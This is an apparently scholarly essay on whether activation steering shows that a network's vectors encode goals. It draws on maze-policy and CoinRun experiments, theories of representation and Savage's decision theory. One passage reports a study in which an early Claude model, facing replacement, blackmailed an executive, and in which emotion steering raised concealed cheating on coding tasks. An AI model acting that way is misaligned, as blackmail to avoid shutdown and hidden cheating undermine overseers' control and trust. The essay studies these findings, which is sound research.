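# Does steering a network with an activation vector show that the vector encodes a goal?

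## Steering vectors, goals and the inference in question

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, combines them in ways fixed by training, and produces a new list of numbers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Activation steering means changing some of these numbers while the network runs in order to change what the network does. Researchers usually do this by adding the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, each time. This doesn't retrain the network, so the old behaviour returns when they stop adding the vector.

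People and machines can change direction without changing their goal, because they come to represent their surroundings differently. So when steering makes an agent go competently to a different place than before, the vector doesn't necessarily encode a goal, even though the result sometimes looks like a change of purpose and some researchers have concluded that it is one.

### Adding a vector

The debate started with a small network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes with a piece of cheese in them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied this network. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze, and its output is a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The network is called a policy because it maps what an agent observes to probabilities of actions. It has 15 convolutional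 layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and about halfway through it has a layer with 32,768 activations.

An earlier blog post on the same work, by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, explains the method with an imaginary network that has only two activations in its hidden layer, a layer between input and output. Show this network a maze with cheese and the activations are (1, 3). Show it the same maze without cheese and they are (0, 2). The two images are a contrast pair, because they differ in one respect only, and the steering vector is the difference between their activations:

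(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

Now suppose the mouse has moved to another square, where the activations would ordinarily be (2, 5). Subtracting the vector changes them to (1, 4), and the rest of the network uses these new values. Suppose also that the final layer scores "left", the way to the cheese, by adding the two activations, and gives "right" a fixed score of 6. The subtraction then lowers the score for left from 7 to 5, so the network's choice changes from left to right.

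In general, if h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and v for the vector, the altered activations are

h′ = h + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength of the intervention and, if negative, turns addition into subtraction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the same formula for language models, where h also depends on the position in the text. There researchers often average over many inputs. One common recipe, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes, takes the mean activations for texts that contain some concept and subtracts the mean for texts that lack it.

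We can't tell from this arithmetic what (1, 1) represents. The researchers called it the "cheese vector" because of how they made it. At the square where they computed it, subtracting it is exactly the same as hiding the cheese, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), the activations for the empty maze. Turner and colleagues point out that this identity fails once the mouse moves, and they applied the vector throughout the maze, so their actual intervention was not simply equivalent to hiding the cheese. Still, in the toy case, the vector redirects the mouse by cancelling a difference in the picture, and we can explain that without saying the mouse wants anything.

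### From redirection to goal

The post opens by announcing that its authors had "modified the net's runtime goals". The paper reports "goal representations" and calls one of its vectors "motivational". Its authors had other evidence besides steering, but the part of the reasoning that rests on steering runs like this:

1. Adding v to the agent's activations makes the agent head for X.
2. So v has a causal role in the agent's pursuit of X.
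3. So v encodes the goal X.

Step 1 is an observation. Step 2 needs some controls (a random vector of the same size should not have the same effect) and may hold only in the situations the researchers tried, but few people would dispute it. The disagreement is about step 3.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take up this move as one of their case studies. What a steering experiment establishes, they write, is that

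p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

Here y is the output, and "do" marks a value that the researcher has set by intervening, not just observed. This shows that v is a "control handle". The claim that the network represents the concept is stronger, because it requires v to correspond to a variable that the network's own computation uses. A vector could give control without meeting this requirement. It might mix several concepts, be one of many vectors with the same effect, or exploit a shortcut that the network would not normally take. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on new kinds of input, affect only the concept in question, and ideally combine in the right way with the network's other computations.

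They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of neural networks and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The figure is rough because it depends on what they took verbs such as "encodes" to mean. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

Their demands close only part of the gap, though. Even if v meets all of them and is a stable variable that the network uses all the time, it could be the variable for where X is. An agent that finds its way to things needs a variable like that, and changing it will change where the agent goes. Step 3 therefore contains two claims, that v encodes something about X and that it encodes X as a goal, and a researcher could prove the first without providing evidence for the second.

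A vector's label also does not guarantee its effect. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests on Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small language model, with a vector built to favour correct answers to test questions. The vector gave more help to whichever answer had a head start, correct or incorrect, which roughly means the answer the model already gave more probability. Conversely, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model navigating a grid had activations whose structure fitted a description of it as pursuing a goal, but simple replacement of those activations did not reliably change what it did.

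Much of the argument over goals comes from running together three claims:

- v changes the agent's behaviour;
- v changes what the agent wants;
- v itself encodes what the agent wants.

A false rumour that a bar is about to close makes people order drinks without changing their tastes, so showing that a steering vector v changes behaviour does not show that it changes a want. Salted peanuts make people order drinks by changing what they want, but salt does not encode a drink. Showing that v changes a want therefore does not show that v encodes it. Failure to change behaviour proves little either, because a person can have a real desire that a stronger one outweighs.

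### Belief, desire and direction of fit

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a long tradition in which a belief represents how things are, while a desire represents a state of affairs to bring about, or ranks several of them. A belief and a desire can be about the same thing. The difference between them is usually explained with an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

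In 1957 Anscombe described a man shopping with a list and a detective who writes down what the man buys. If the purchases don't match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Michael Thompson, in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), explains the difference by how each would correct the mismatch, with the detective changing his list and the shopper changing what is in his basket. Anscombe was writing about people's knowledge of what they are intentionally doing. Philosophers have since named the contrast "direction of fit" and applied it to belief and desire. A belief should match the world, as the detective's record should match the purchases, whereas a desire is like the shopping list in that the world is to be changed to match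 it.

The two lists may be identical. Someone who finds a sheet of paper reading "milk, bread" cannot tell from the words whose list it is, and neither can someone who reads "cheese, top left" off a network's activations tell which kind of list they have found. Changing what is written does not settle the matter either. If the shopper also has an inventory of his kitchen cupboard, crossing milk off the inventory will send him to buy milk just as surely as adding it to his shopping list, although the inventory is a record of what is in the cupboard.

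The philosopher Michael Smith tried to replace the picture with a claim about dispositions, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and criticise in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Roughly, if someone believes that p and then seems to perceive that p is false, the belief tends to disappear, whereas a desire that p tends to survive the same experience and disposes the person to bring p about. A man who opens an empty coffee tin stops believing he has coffee, but he still wants coffee and may go out to buy some.

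This usefully describes something an experimenter could look for, but it must be applied carefully to steering. A researcher who adds v at every step keeps it there whatever the agent perceives, so v would persist despite contrary perceptions even if it carried only information about the maze. The test must instead be applied to the state that the network produces for itself and that v supposedly imitates. That is still difficult for the maze network, which has no memory and computes all its activations afresh from each image.

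Sobel and Copp think Smith's account fails for people too. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she thinks the appearance is misleading. If Smith replies that only perceptions she trusts should count, he is using belief to explain belief. Sobel and Copp also describe a fair-weather fan who wants her football team to win but stops wanting this once the team starts losing. These are good objections to a definition but weaker ones to a rule of thumb, which is enough for an experimenter who wants evidence about a particular network, if it agrees with other signs. *A State of Besire* (2021) notes a rival, normative understanding of direction of fit, on which beliefs and desires differ in the standards that apply to them. Anscombe's discussion of mistakes suggests this understanding, but interventions on a network bear more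 directly on the causal version.

Smith's account of desire belongs to a family that the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Desire* (2009) calls action-based and describes as the most widely held. On its more careful version, to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about. The definition mentions belief because a bare tendency to produce some movement is not enough for desire. A woman with a stutter, for example, is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. If Nora wants tea, she will put the kettle on, but she will also ask a friend or go to a shop if that seems a better way to get it. Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample even to this version. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may, out of nerves, serve that way, though he does not want to double-fault.

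### Three readings of a vector

A woman who has coffee at the same café every morning walks to a different one today. She may think the usual café is shut, she may want tea, which only the other café serves, or a friend may have taken her by the shoulders and turned her round. The walk looks the same from across the street in each case, but we can tell the explanations apart by changing something else. If she learns that the usual café is open, she will go back if she thought it was shut, but keep going if she wants tea. If her friend turned her round, she has no new reason to walk in that direction, and where she ends up depends on the layout of the streets.

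The same explanations could apply to a steering vector v. On the world-model reading, v carries information about how things are, including what the agent perceives and where. On the desire reading, v specifies an outcome the system works to bring about, or how strongly it does so. On the action reading, v promotes a particular output or movement, whatever outcome that leads to. A single vector may do some of each. The way researchers choose vectors may also favour the action reading. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that features which promote outputs work better for steering than features which respond to inputs, so someone who tries many candidates and keeps the one with the largest effect may well end up with a vector that fits this reading.

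It can be hard to choose between interpretations when steering is the main evidence, as a dispute over language models shows. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. They then put an early version of the model in a scenario where it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic concluded that the model has "functional emotions", internal representations that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people. The company did not claim that the model feels anything.

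Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors track the kind of situation the model is dealing with, such as an agent running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick them up. Emotions are not goals, but this proposal is close to the world-model reading. Adding the "desperate" vector would change which situation the model represents itself as being in, and its behaviour would change as a result.

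One of the weaker arguments for this comes from a later model, whose activity along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd on the emotional view, but people who wrongly think they have finished a proof are pleased too. A more interesting result is that adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating on programming tasks while the model's writing could stay calm and methodical. Peiris takes this as evidence against desperation as the cause, while Anthropic takes it to show that an emotion representation can act without visible signs. As Peiris says, both hypotheses predict that steering will change behaviour, so Peiris proposes measuring instead whether the emotion vectors are active at all in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing and where another method has already found features for concealment and for avoiding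 suspicion.

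## What shows that an internal state represents something

A steering vector that encodes a goal must represent something. Machine-learning researchers often make this true by definition, because they call any list of activations a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for states that help explain what a system does. In one of her examples, a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation may be false, but it makes sense only if something inside the model represents words' parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

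### Harding's three criteria

Harding divides the model in two at some layer. The earlier part turns an input s into activations h(s), and the later part turns these into an output. She proposes that the activations represent a property Z of the inputs, such as part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

- Information: across the inputs of the task, the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
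- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about Z for a particular input.

The information criterion rules out activations that have nothing to do with Z. Researchers test this criterion with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict Z from the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about Z. But the model may not use that information, just as a tree does not use the information its rings carry about the rainfall of past summers. The use criterion rules out such cases. The misrepresentation criterion rules out states that stand for whatever causes them. Such a state could never be wrong, so it could not explain the model's mistakes, which are a large part of what researchers want to explain.

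To test whether the model uses information about a property Z, Harding would remove that information from the activations and leave everything else in place. Nobody knows how the later layers extract Z from the activations, so she suggests training several probes that predict Z well and are built like the later layers (linear probes if those layers are linear), and treating each probe as a guess at how the layers do it. An ablating intervention has to make all of these probes' predictions of Z less certain, while barely changing the predictions of probes for other properties. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

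The condition about other properties prevents researchers from attributing an effect to the wrong information. Given "The man with the children ... at us", a model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. The model may have been using that information, but the preference might also have disappeared because the intervention scrambled the model's analysis of which words belong together.

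To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead changes the activations so that the probes' predictions move closer to the truth, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves. In the waltzes example, this means pushing the probes' predictions towards "noun". If the model then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word. If it doesn't, misrepresentation at that layer doesn't explain the error.

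No experiment can fully meet these conditions, since nobody can train every plausible probe or list every other property. Harding accepts this and treats representation as a matter of degree.

Steering loosely resembles these tests. Harding describes a more general intervention, of which correcting is one case, that pushes the probes towards any label the researcher chooses. Adding a steering vector may do this, but only if the relevant probes move and the others don't, and a change in behaviour doesn't show that either condition is met. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that some part of a network's activations might have the same value for every possible input. It would then carry no information about anything, and resampling it (replacing it with its value on another input) would change nothing. Yet pushing it to a value that it never normally takes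 could still alter the output. The researcher would then be controlling the network through a state that fails Harding's first criterion.

### The ripe apple

Neuroscientists have worked on the same problem for much longer. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort neuroscientists' evidence into four "dimensions". In their example, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one. The researchers want to know whether the neural response, r, represents the apple's ripeness, s. Any other feature, such as the apple's colour or packaging, is n.

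Three of the dimensions rely on information theory. The entropy H(s) measures our uncertainty about s, so that the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. H(s|r) is the uncertainty about s that remains, on average, once we know r. The mutual information I(s;r) is the difference, H(s) − H(s|r), or how much r tells us about s. Then:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

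Sensitivity is the share of our uncertainty about ripeness that r removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in r that ripeness explains. Invariance falls as other features explain more of the variation in r that remains when we hold ripeness fixed. All three range from 0 to 1.

Suppose half the apples are ripe, half have red packaging regardless of ripeness, and r takes a different value for each of the four combinations. Then H(s) is 1 bit, H(r) is 2 bits, and I(s;r) is 1 bit because r determines whether the apple is ripe. Sensitivity is 1, specificity is 1/2, and invariance is 0 because packaging accounts for all the variation in r that ripeness does not. If that remaining variation were random noise instead, specificity would still be 1/2 but invariance would be 1. A decoder that predicts s from r would be perfectly accurate in both cases.

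These measures can mislead when researchers leave out a relevant feature. If they test only a variety of apple that is red when ripe and green when unripe, they cannot distinguish a response to colour from a response to ripeness, however they analyse the data. They also need a variety that can be green when ripe, because a response to colour alone will not separate ripe green apples from unripe ones.

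The fourth dimension is functionality, which means that later processes use r, for instance in deciding whether to eat. It has no formula of this kind, because use is causal and mutual information measures only statistical dependence. Pohl and colleagues imagine a brain area that picks up activity spilling over from r but has no role in handling ripeness. Its activity would carry information about the apple and predict what the person does, so decoding would make the area look like part of the decision. If researchers changed the activity there while showing the same apple, the person would decide as before, whereas changing r could change the decision. The main advantage of intervening over decoding is that it can reveal this difference. Better statistics can narrow the possibilities, but observation alone can't exclude a common cause that nobody recorded.

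The other measures are still needed alongside intervention, though. When researchers used drugs to silence number-sensitive neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys, the monkeys stopped responding to the number of items they saw, so the neurons are functional. But in one brain-imaging study of the parietal cortex, the number that produced the strongest response depended on the size of the items, and some neuroscientists suspect that the region represents a mixture of number and size. Silencing the neurons doesn't settle whether the region represents number alone or a mixture, because it would disrupt judgements of number either way.

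### False positives and false negatives

Neuroscientists often can't intervene on neural activity, so they show that a response carries information about some feature, and that people perform better on the trials where the decoder does better. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that this isn't enough to show that the response represents the feature, and that, in general, it isn't enough to show that a response correlates with a feature and causes behaviour.

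His example of a false positive is mass. Suppose the visual system doesn't represent the mass of objects but does represent their texture. People can still judge which of two objects is heavier, because they know that rocky things usually weigh more than papery ones. A decoder trained on their brain activity can also use texture to predict mass. Mass then correlates with the brain response, the response affects the judgement, and the researchers wrongly conclude that vision represents mass.

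Behavioural tests can give false negatives because people may ignore something they perceive, or the visual system may compute something that never reaches the processes that make decisions. For example, the visual system may represent the colour of a white shirt in shadow without allowing for the poor light, before we see the shirt as white. That earlier representation is unlikely to be directly available to guide behaviour, so a behavioural test will probably miss it.

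I think false positives are the more serious problem for work on neural networks. Researchers can intervene on any layer of a network, so they can detect a state's effects even if the state isn't available for a separate report. Ablating the state should affect the output if later layers depend on it and have no other source for the same information. But Harding's controls deal with the texture problem only if somebody thinks to train a probe for texture.

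Brooke-Wilson favours a theory due to King and Gallistel, on which internal states represent things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. In symbols, there is a mapping f with

f(x) ∗ f(y) = f(x ∗ y)

where the star on the right combines two things in the world and the star on the left combines the corresponding states in the brain. A state that represents mass should therefore interact with states for volume and velocity, and help to predict how deeply a falling object will dent a pillow. Finding the whole family of states is better evidence than decoding mass alone, since a coincidence with texture is less likely to reproduce all of these relations. It is also evidence of a particular kind, that the brain contains a model of the world.

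### An agent that stopped seeing buzzsaws

An early experiment shows how much changing a network's perception can affect its behavior. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin, avoiding enemies and stationary buzzsaws. The network takes one image at a time as input and outputs probabilities for its actions and an estimate of its chance of success. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to particular kinds of objects. They then edited the network's weights by hand to make it blind to buzzsaws. This edit is permanent, unlike steering, but it raises the same question about what changed in the network.

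They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed for each reason:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to be blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edit made the agent about 34 times as likely to fail because of a buzzsaw and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. The edited agent still did much better than the original network did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting them. If these had fully replaced the feature, the edit would have changed nothing, and a researcher might have concluded that the network didn't use the feature.

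The buzzsaw feature does well on Harding's criteria. It carries information about buzzsaws, and the network uses it to avoid them. There is also some evidence of misrepresentation. At one point the network mistook its own character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and its estimate of its chance of success fell from 94% to 85%. The mistake was too brief to affect play, and nobody tried Harding's correcting intervention on it, but it is the kind of error her third criterion requires.

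The edited agent may have lost its aversion to buzzsaws, but the simpler explanation is that it wanted the coin as much as ever and didn't see them. The failure rates are consistent with both explanations, since in either case the agent would run into buzzsaws and still avoid enemies. The better evidence that it didn't see them is that the feature belongs to a layer full of similar features for walls, platforms and boxes, which respond to what is in the picture and where. The feature's similarity to the others in its layer, rather than its passing the three criteria, is a good reason to call it perceptual.

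### An unmet desire is not an error

For simplicity, Pohl and colleagues focus on representations of the state of the world. They note that representations of goals can occur independently of that state, and that a full account would also have to cover values and motor commands. This is a large omission for our purposes. For example, if an agent wants cheese in every situation, its desire may not show up in any activation that varies. A constant activation has zero entropy, so it carries no information about anything, and a decoder can't detect the desire from it.

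Other goals vary with the input, and these can pass the tests as easily as beliefs can. A delivery robot might scan and store the address on each parcel, and also keep a record of its own position. The stored address carries information about the label, and the robot uses it. If the scanner reads 41 as 14, correcting the stored number improves the delivery. The stored address therefore meets all three of Harding's criteria for representing the label, and it is also the nearest thing the robot has to a goal. The stored position meets the same criteria, but it only records where the robot is.

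While the parcel is still in the van, the stored address doesn't match the parcel's location, but this isn't an error because the robot is still making the delivery. If we "corrected" the address to match the parcel's current position, the robot would stop where it was. The only error we found in the address was about the label, and to find it we had to treat the address as a record. Desires have a different direction of fit from beliefs. An unmet desire is satisfied by changing the world to match it, so the mismatch can't count as misrepresentation in the sense that applies to beliefs.

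Applying the correcting test to agents raises another problem, because the researcher chooses the standard for judging whether the output has improved. Suppose a mouse that used to look for cheese now prefers water. Its score for finding cheese goes down, and changing its internal state back makes the score go up again. The score would fall and recover in the same way if the mouse had been mistaken about where the cheese was and someone corrected the mistake, so measuring success by cheese can make a new desire look like a false belief.

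I think these criteria can establish what a state is about without establishing whether it is belief-like or desire-like. The apples show why more decoding won't necessarily help. If a mouse always goes for the cheese, where the cheese is and where the mouse is trying to go will coincide as reliably as redness and ripeness did in the first variety, so a response that carries information about one will carry the same information about the other. To tell the two apart, we would need cases in which the mouse can see the cheese but doesn't want it.

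Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, finds a similar gap in the philosophical literature. She distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. Philosophers have mostly said that a state is a representation because it tracks something or stands in for something in reasoning. Neither account clearly extends to desires, since a desire for cheese doesn't have to track any cheese.

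She proposes that a directive state is a representation if it helps bring about an outcome and isn't tied to any particular behaviour. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen, but it would be odd to say they represent a command to distribute it. She calls such states triggers and gives another example, the firing of a motor neuron that makes a muscle contract. The robot's stored address is different because the robot uses it to deliver the parcel to number 41 by whatever streets are open.

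If a steering vector sends an agent to the same place by different routes, it isn't just triggering a movement, which counts against the action reading. But this doesn't distinguish the desire reading from the world-model reading. The robot's street map also helps it deliver parcels by many different routes, and Ward accepts that a single state can both carry information and shape behaviour.

### What the rest of the system does with the state

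The best reply is that using a state involves more than the state making a difference to the output. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) discusses a list that can serve as a record or as an instruction. Which one it is depends on what people do with it, and the same could be true of states inside a network.

On her theory, one part of a system produces a state and another part, the consumer, acts on it. When the state is descriptive, the producer's function is to make it match the world so that the consumer can do its job. When the state is directive, the consumer's function is to make the world match the state. An engineer could easily apply this by reading the delivery robot's program. One routine keeps updating the stored position as the robot moves. Another keeps the robot driving until the position matches the address, which that routine never changes.

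Nicholas Shea's theory, which Harding uses to motivate her criteria, also depends on what a state contributes to the system. On this theory, a state represents a property when the information it carries about that property helps explain how the system performs a task, and the task must be one that the system performs robustly and that learning or selection has stabilised. A supporter of either theory can therefore say that attitude is a further fact about how the system works, beyond content, and that we can find it by looking at more of the system.

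I think this is right, but it makes Harding's test for use too coarse to answer our question. Geiger and colleagues say that ablation studies in general are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not characterise how. We can't always work out how from the network's history either. If training rewards a mouse for reaching cheese, it will favour both a state that records where the cheese is and a state that sets where to go, because both help. To tell which kind of state we have found, we have to find out what the later layers do with it.

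Millikan thinks that some representations, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations, are descriptive and directive at once. A honeybee's dance, for example, both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees to it. Purely descriptive states are useless until they combine with representations of goals, so an animal that has them must be capable of at least simple practical inference. A small network that always pursues the same thing may not need such inference. Its representation of cheese at the top left might directly cause it to move up and left, without a separate desire.

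Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the problem is much wider. Teleosemantics is the family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain content by biological function. Artiga argues that its central principles, combined with the claim about pushmi-pullyu states, imply that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu state. That would be a problem for the reply, which relies on the theory to tell beliefs from desires. Even if he is wrong about representations in general, simple agents are where a state is most likely to both describe the world and direct action. We have better grounds for calling a state a belief if the agent can combine it with different desires and act differently as a result. An experimenter can test for this by changing what the agent wants without changing what it perceives.

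## A constructed agent: changing a belief and changing a desire can look the same

Nobody knows in advance which variables a trained network uses, so a network is poorly suited to checking whether a test for belief or desire works. We can try the tests first on an agent simple enough to write down in full.

The agent stands at a fork. The left arm may contain cheese, which is worth v = 10 to the agent, and the agent gives this a probability of p = 0.5. If there is no cheese, the left arm is empty. The right arm contains seeds worth 6, for certain. The agent scores both arms and takes the one with the higher score:

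score(left) = p × v + b

score(right) = 6

Here b is a bonus for turning left, regardless of what is in the left arm, and it starts at 0. The left arm scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent goes right.

Now suppose a steering vector changes one of these variables and leaves the others alone. It could change:

- the belief, by raising p to 0.8, so that left scores 0.8 × 10 = 8;
- the desire, by raising v to 16, so that left scores 0.5 × 16 = 8;
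- the action, by raising b to 3, so that left scores 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8.

In all three cases the agent goes left, since left scores 8 and right scores 6. Offering it better seeds doesn't help us tell the cases apart, because every version of the agent switches back to the right once the seeds are worth more than 8. However long we watch the agent at this fork, we can learn only about the sum.

### Four other choices

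To separate the three changes we need choices that combine p, v and b differently:

- Side bet: the agent can have sugar water worth 4 if the cheese is on the left and nothing otherwise, or a sure 2.5.
- Trade-off: the agent can have cheese for certain, or a rival prize worth 12.
- Look: before choosing an arm, the agent can pay 2 to find out whether the cheese is there.
- Swap: the arm that may contain cheese is now on the right, with the same odds, and the seeds are on the left.

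In the side bet and the trade-off, the agent answers by pressing one of two buttons, so that turning left doesn't come into it.

| Test | Unchanged | Belief (p = 0.8) | Desire (v = 16) | Action (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side bet, against 2.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2, refuses | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, accepts | 0.5 × 4 = 2, refuses | 0.5 × 4 = 2, refuses |
| Certain cheese, against 12 | 10, takes rival | 10, takes rival | 16, takes cheese | 10, takes rival |
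| Look, for 2 | worth 2, indifferent | worth 1.2, refuses | worth 3, buys | depends (see below) |
| Swap, left against right | 6 to 5, goes left | 6 to 8, goes right | 6 to 8, goes right | 9 to 5, goes left |

The side bet distinguishes the belief change from the desire change because its prize isn't cheese, so its value depends on p but not on v. If the prize were crumbs of cheese worth 4, the desire change would raise the value of the crumbs to 6.4 and the value of the bet to 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2, the same as after the belief change. Paying the sure alternative in crumbs as well would solve the problem, because the desire change would raise its value from 2.5 to 4 and the agent would refuse the bet.

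The trade-off removes the uncertainty about the cheese. A probability can't exceed 1, so no belief about where the cheese is can make it worth more than 10 to this agent. Devaluation tests on animals apply the same idea in reverse, by making a food worthless. The buttons matter because if the agent had to turn left for the certain cheese, the action change would raise the cheese's score to 10 + 3 = 13, and the agent would seem to want cheese more.

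An agent that looks first will take the cheese if it is there and the seeds if it isn't. After the desire change, this plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11, so looking adds 3 to the 8 the agent expects from going left without looking. After the belief change, the plan's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, so looking adds only 1.2 to the same 8.

It is tempting to say that the agent pays for the look because it wants the cheese more, but v has dropped out of the answer. Both versions of the agent would go left anyway, so looking helps only when the cheese is missing, when it gets them the seeds instead of an empty arm. Its value is therefore

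(1 − p) × 6

which makes the look a second test of belief. A look is worth something only if it can change the choice, a principle that Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, builds into his axioms. If the experimenter locked the right arm, neither agent would pay anything to look, and their refusals would tell us nothing about p.

After the action change, the result depends on how the bonus works. If the agent counts the bonus as a gain, going left is worth 3 even when the arm is empty. Looking then saves only 6 − 3 = 3 half the time, so a look is worth 1.5 and the agent refuses to buy it. If the bonus is instead a push that the agent foresees but doesn't value, the agent expects to be pushed left and get 5 without a look. It expects 8 with a look, so it buys one.

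The swap separates the desire change from the action change, because the agent that wants cheese more follows the cheese and the agent with the bonus keeps turning left. But the unchanged agent also goes left, to get the seeds, so the action change could look like no change. Reducing the seeds to 4 makes the unchanged agent go right, by 5 to 4, while the agent with the bonus still goes left, by 7 to 5.

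In the table, the changed belief is about the cheese arm, wherever the experimenter puts it. A vector could instead make the agent believe there is cheese on the left. After the swap, the agent would expect the seeds on the left and probably cheese as well, so it would go left, just like the agent with the bonus. The swap therefore can't distinguish a belief about a place from a tendency to turn towards it.

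### The same choices from a different belief

The side bet looks decisive because we stipulated that the sugar water is worth 4 wherever the cheese is. Consider an agent that still gives the cheese a probability of 0.5, but that a vector has made care about everything more when the cheese is on the left. All prizes and costs count for 1.6 times as much if the cheese is there and 0.4 times as much if it isn't. This agent scores the options as follows:

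- left arm: 0.5 × 16 = 8
- seeds: 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 6
- side bet: 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2
- sure 2.5: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

It goes left and accepts the side bet. It values certain cheese at 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, the rival at 12, and a look at 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 2.4 − 8 = 1.2. These figures are all the same as those for the belief change, even though this agent's belief hasn't changed.

The example is an instance of a general result about the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who wanted to derive people's probabilities from their choices. As Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, showed, anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates chooses as if maximising

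Σ P(s) × u(x(s))

where s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability of s, x(s) is what the person gets in s, and u is the utility of getting it. The sum is the expected utility of the choice. Savage's theorem appears to provide exactly one P for each such person.

It does so only if u is the same in every state. Take any other probabilities Q that give no possible state a probability of zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s). Then

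Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(x) = P(s) × u(x)

and every option keeps its score, as Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains. In our example, P gives the two states 0.8 and 0.2, and Q gives each of them 0.5, so the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4. Since Q was arbitrary, infinitely many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls the assumption that utility is the same in every state a tacit convention, which the axioms don't imply. No choice between acts of Savage's kind can refute it either.

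Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave an example in 1990 with two currencies, which we can call dollars and euros. If an event E happens, a dollar will buy one euro, and if it doesn't, a dollar will buy half a euro. Someone is equally willing to bet a dollar on E or against it. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think E has a probability of 1/2. But if a euro is worth the same to her either way, a dollar won when E doesn't happen is worth half as much to her as a dollar won when it does, so she must think E has a probability of 1/3. We can't tell from her bets which currency has constant value to her.

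Giving the agent more evidence doesn't help us tell a changed belief from a changed desire. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) note in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that if two such pairs of probabilities and utilities imply the same preferences, they still do after we update both sets of probabilities on the same evidence by Bayes' rule, even though the new probabilities differ from each other.

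Savage answered by describing the prizes more fully. In his example, a man buys a bathing suit for a picnic, but would have bought a tennis racket if he had known there would be no water nearby. The value of the bathing suit seems to depend on the state of the world. Savage replies that the real prizes are experiences, such as a swim with friends, whose value doesn't depend on the state. We could similarly treat "sugar water while the cheese is on the left" as a prize of its own. But Savage's theory requires preferences over options that give the same prize in every state, and Baccelli (2015) objects in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that some of these options are impossible. Here the agent would have to consider getting "sugar water while the cheese is on the left" when the cheese isn't on the left.

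### What the side bet has to assume

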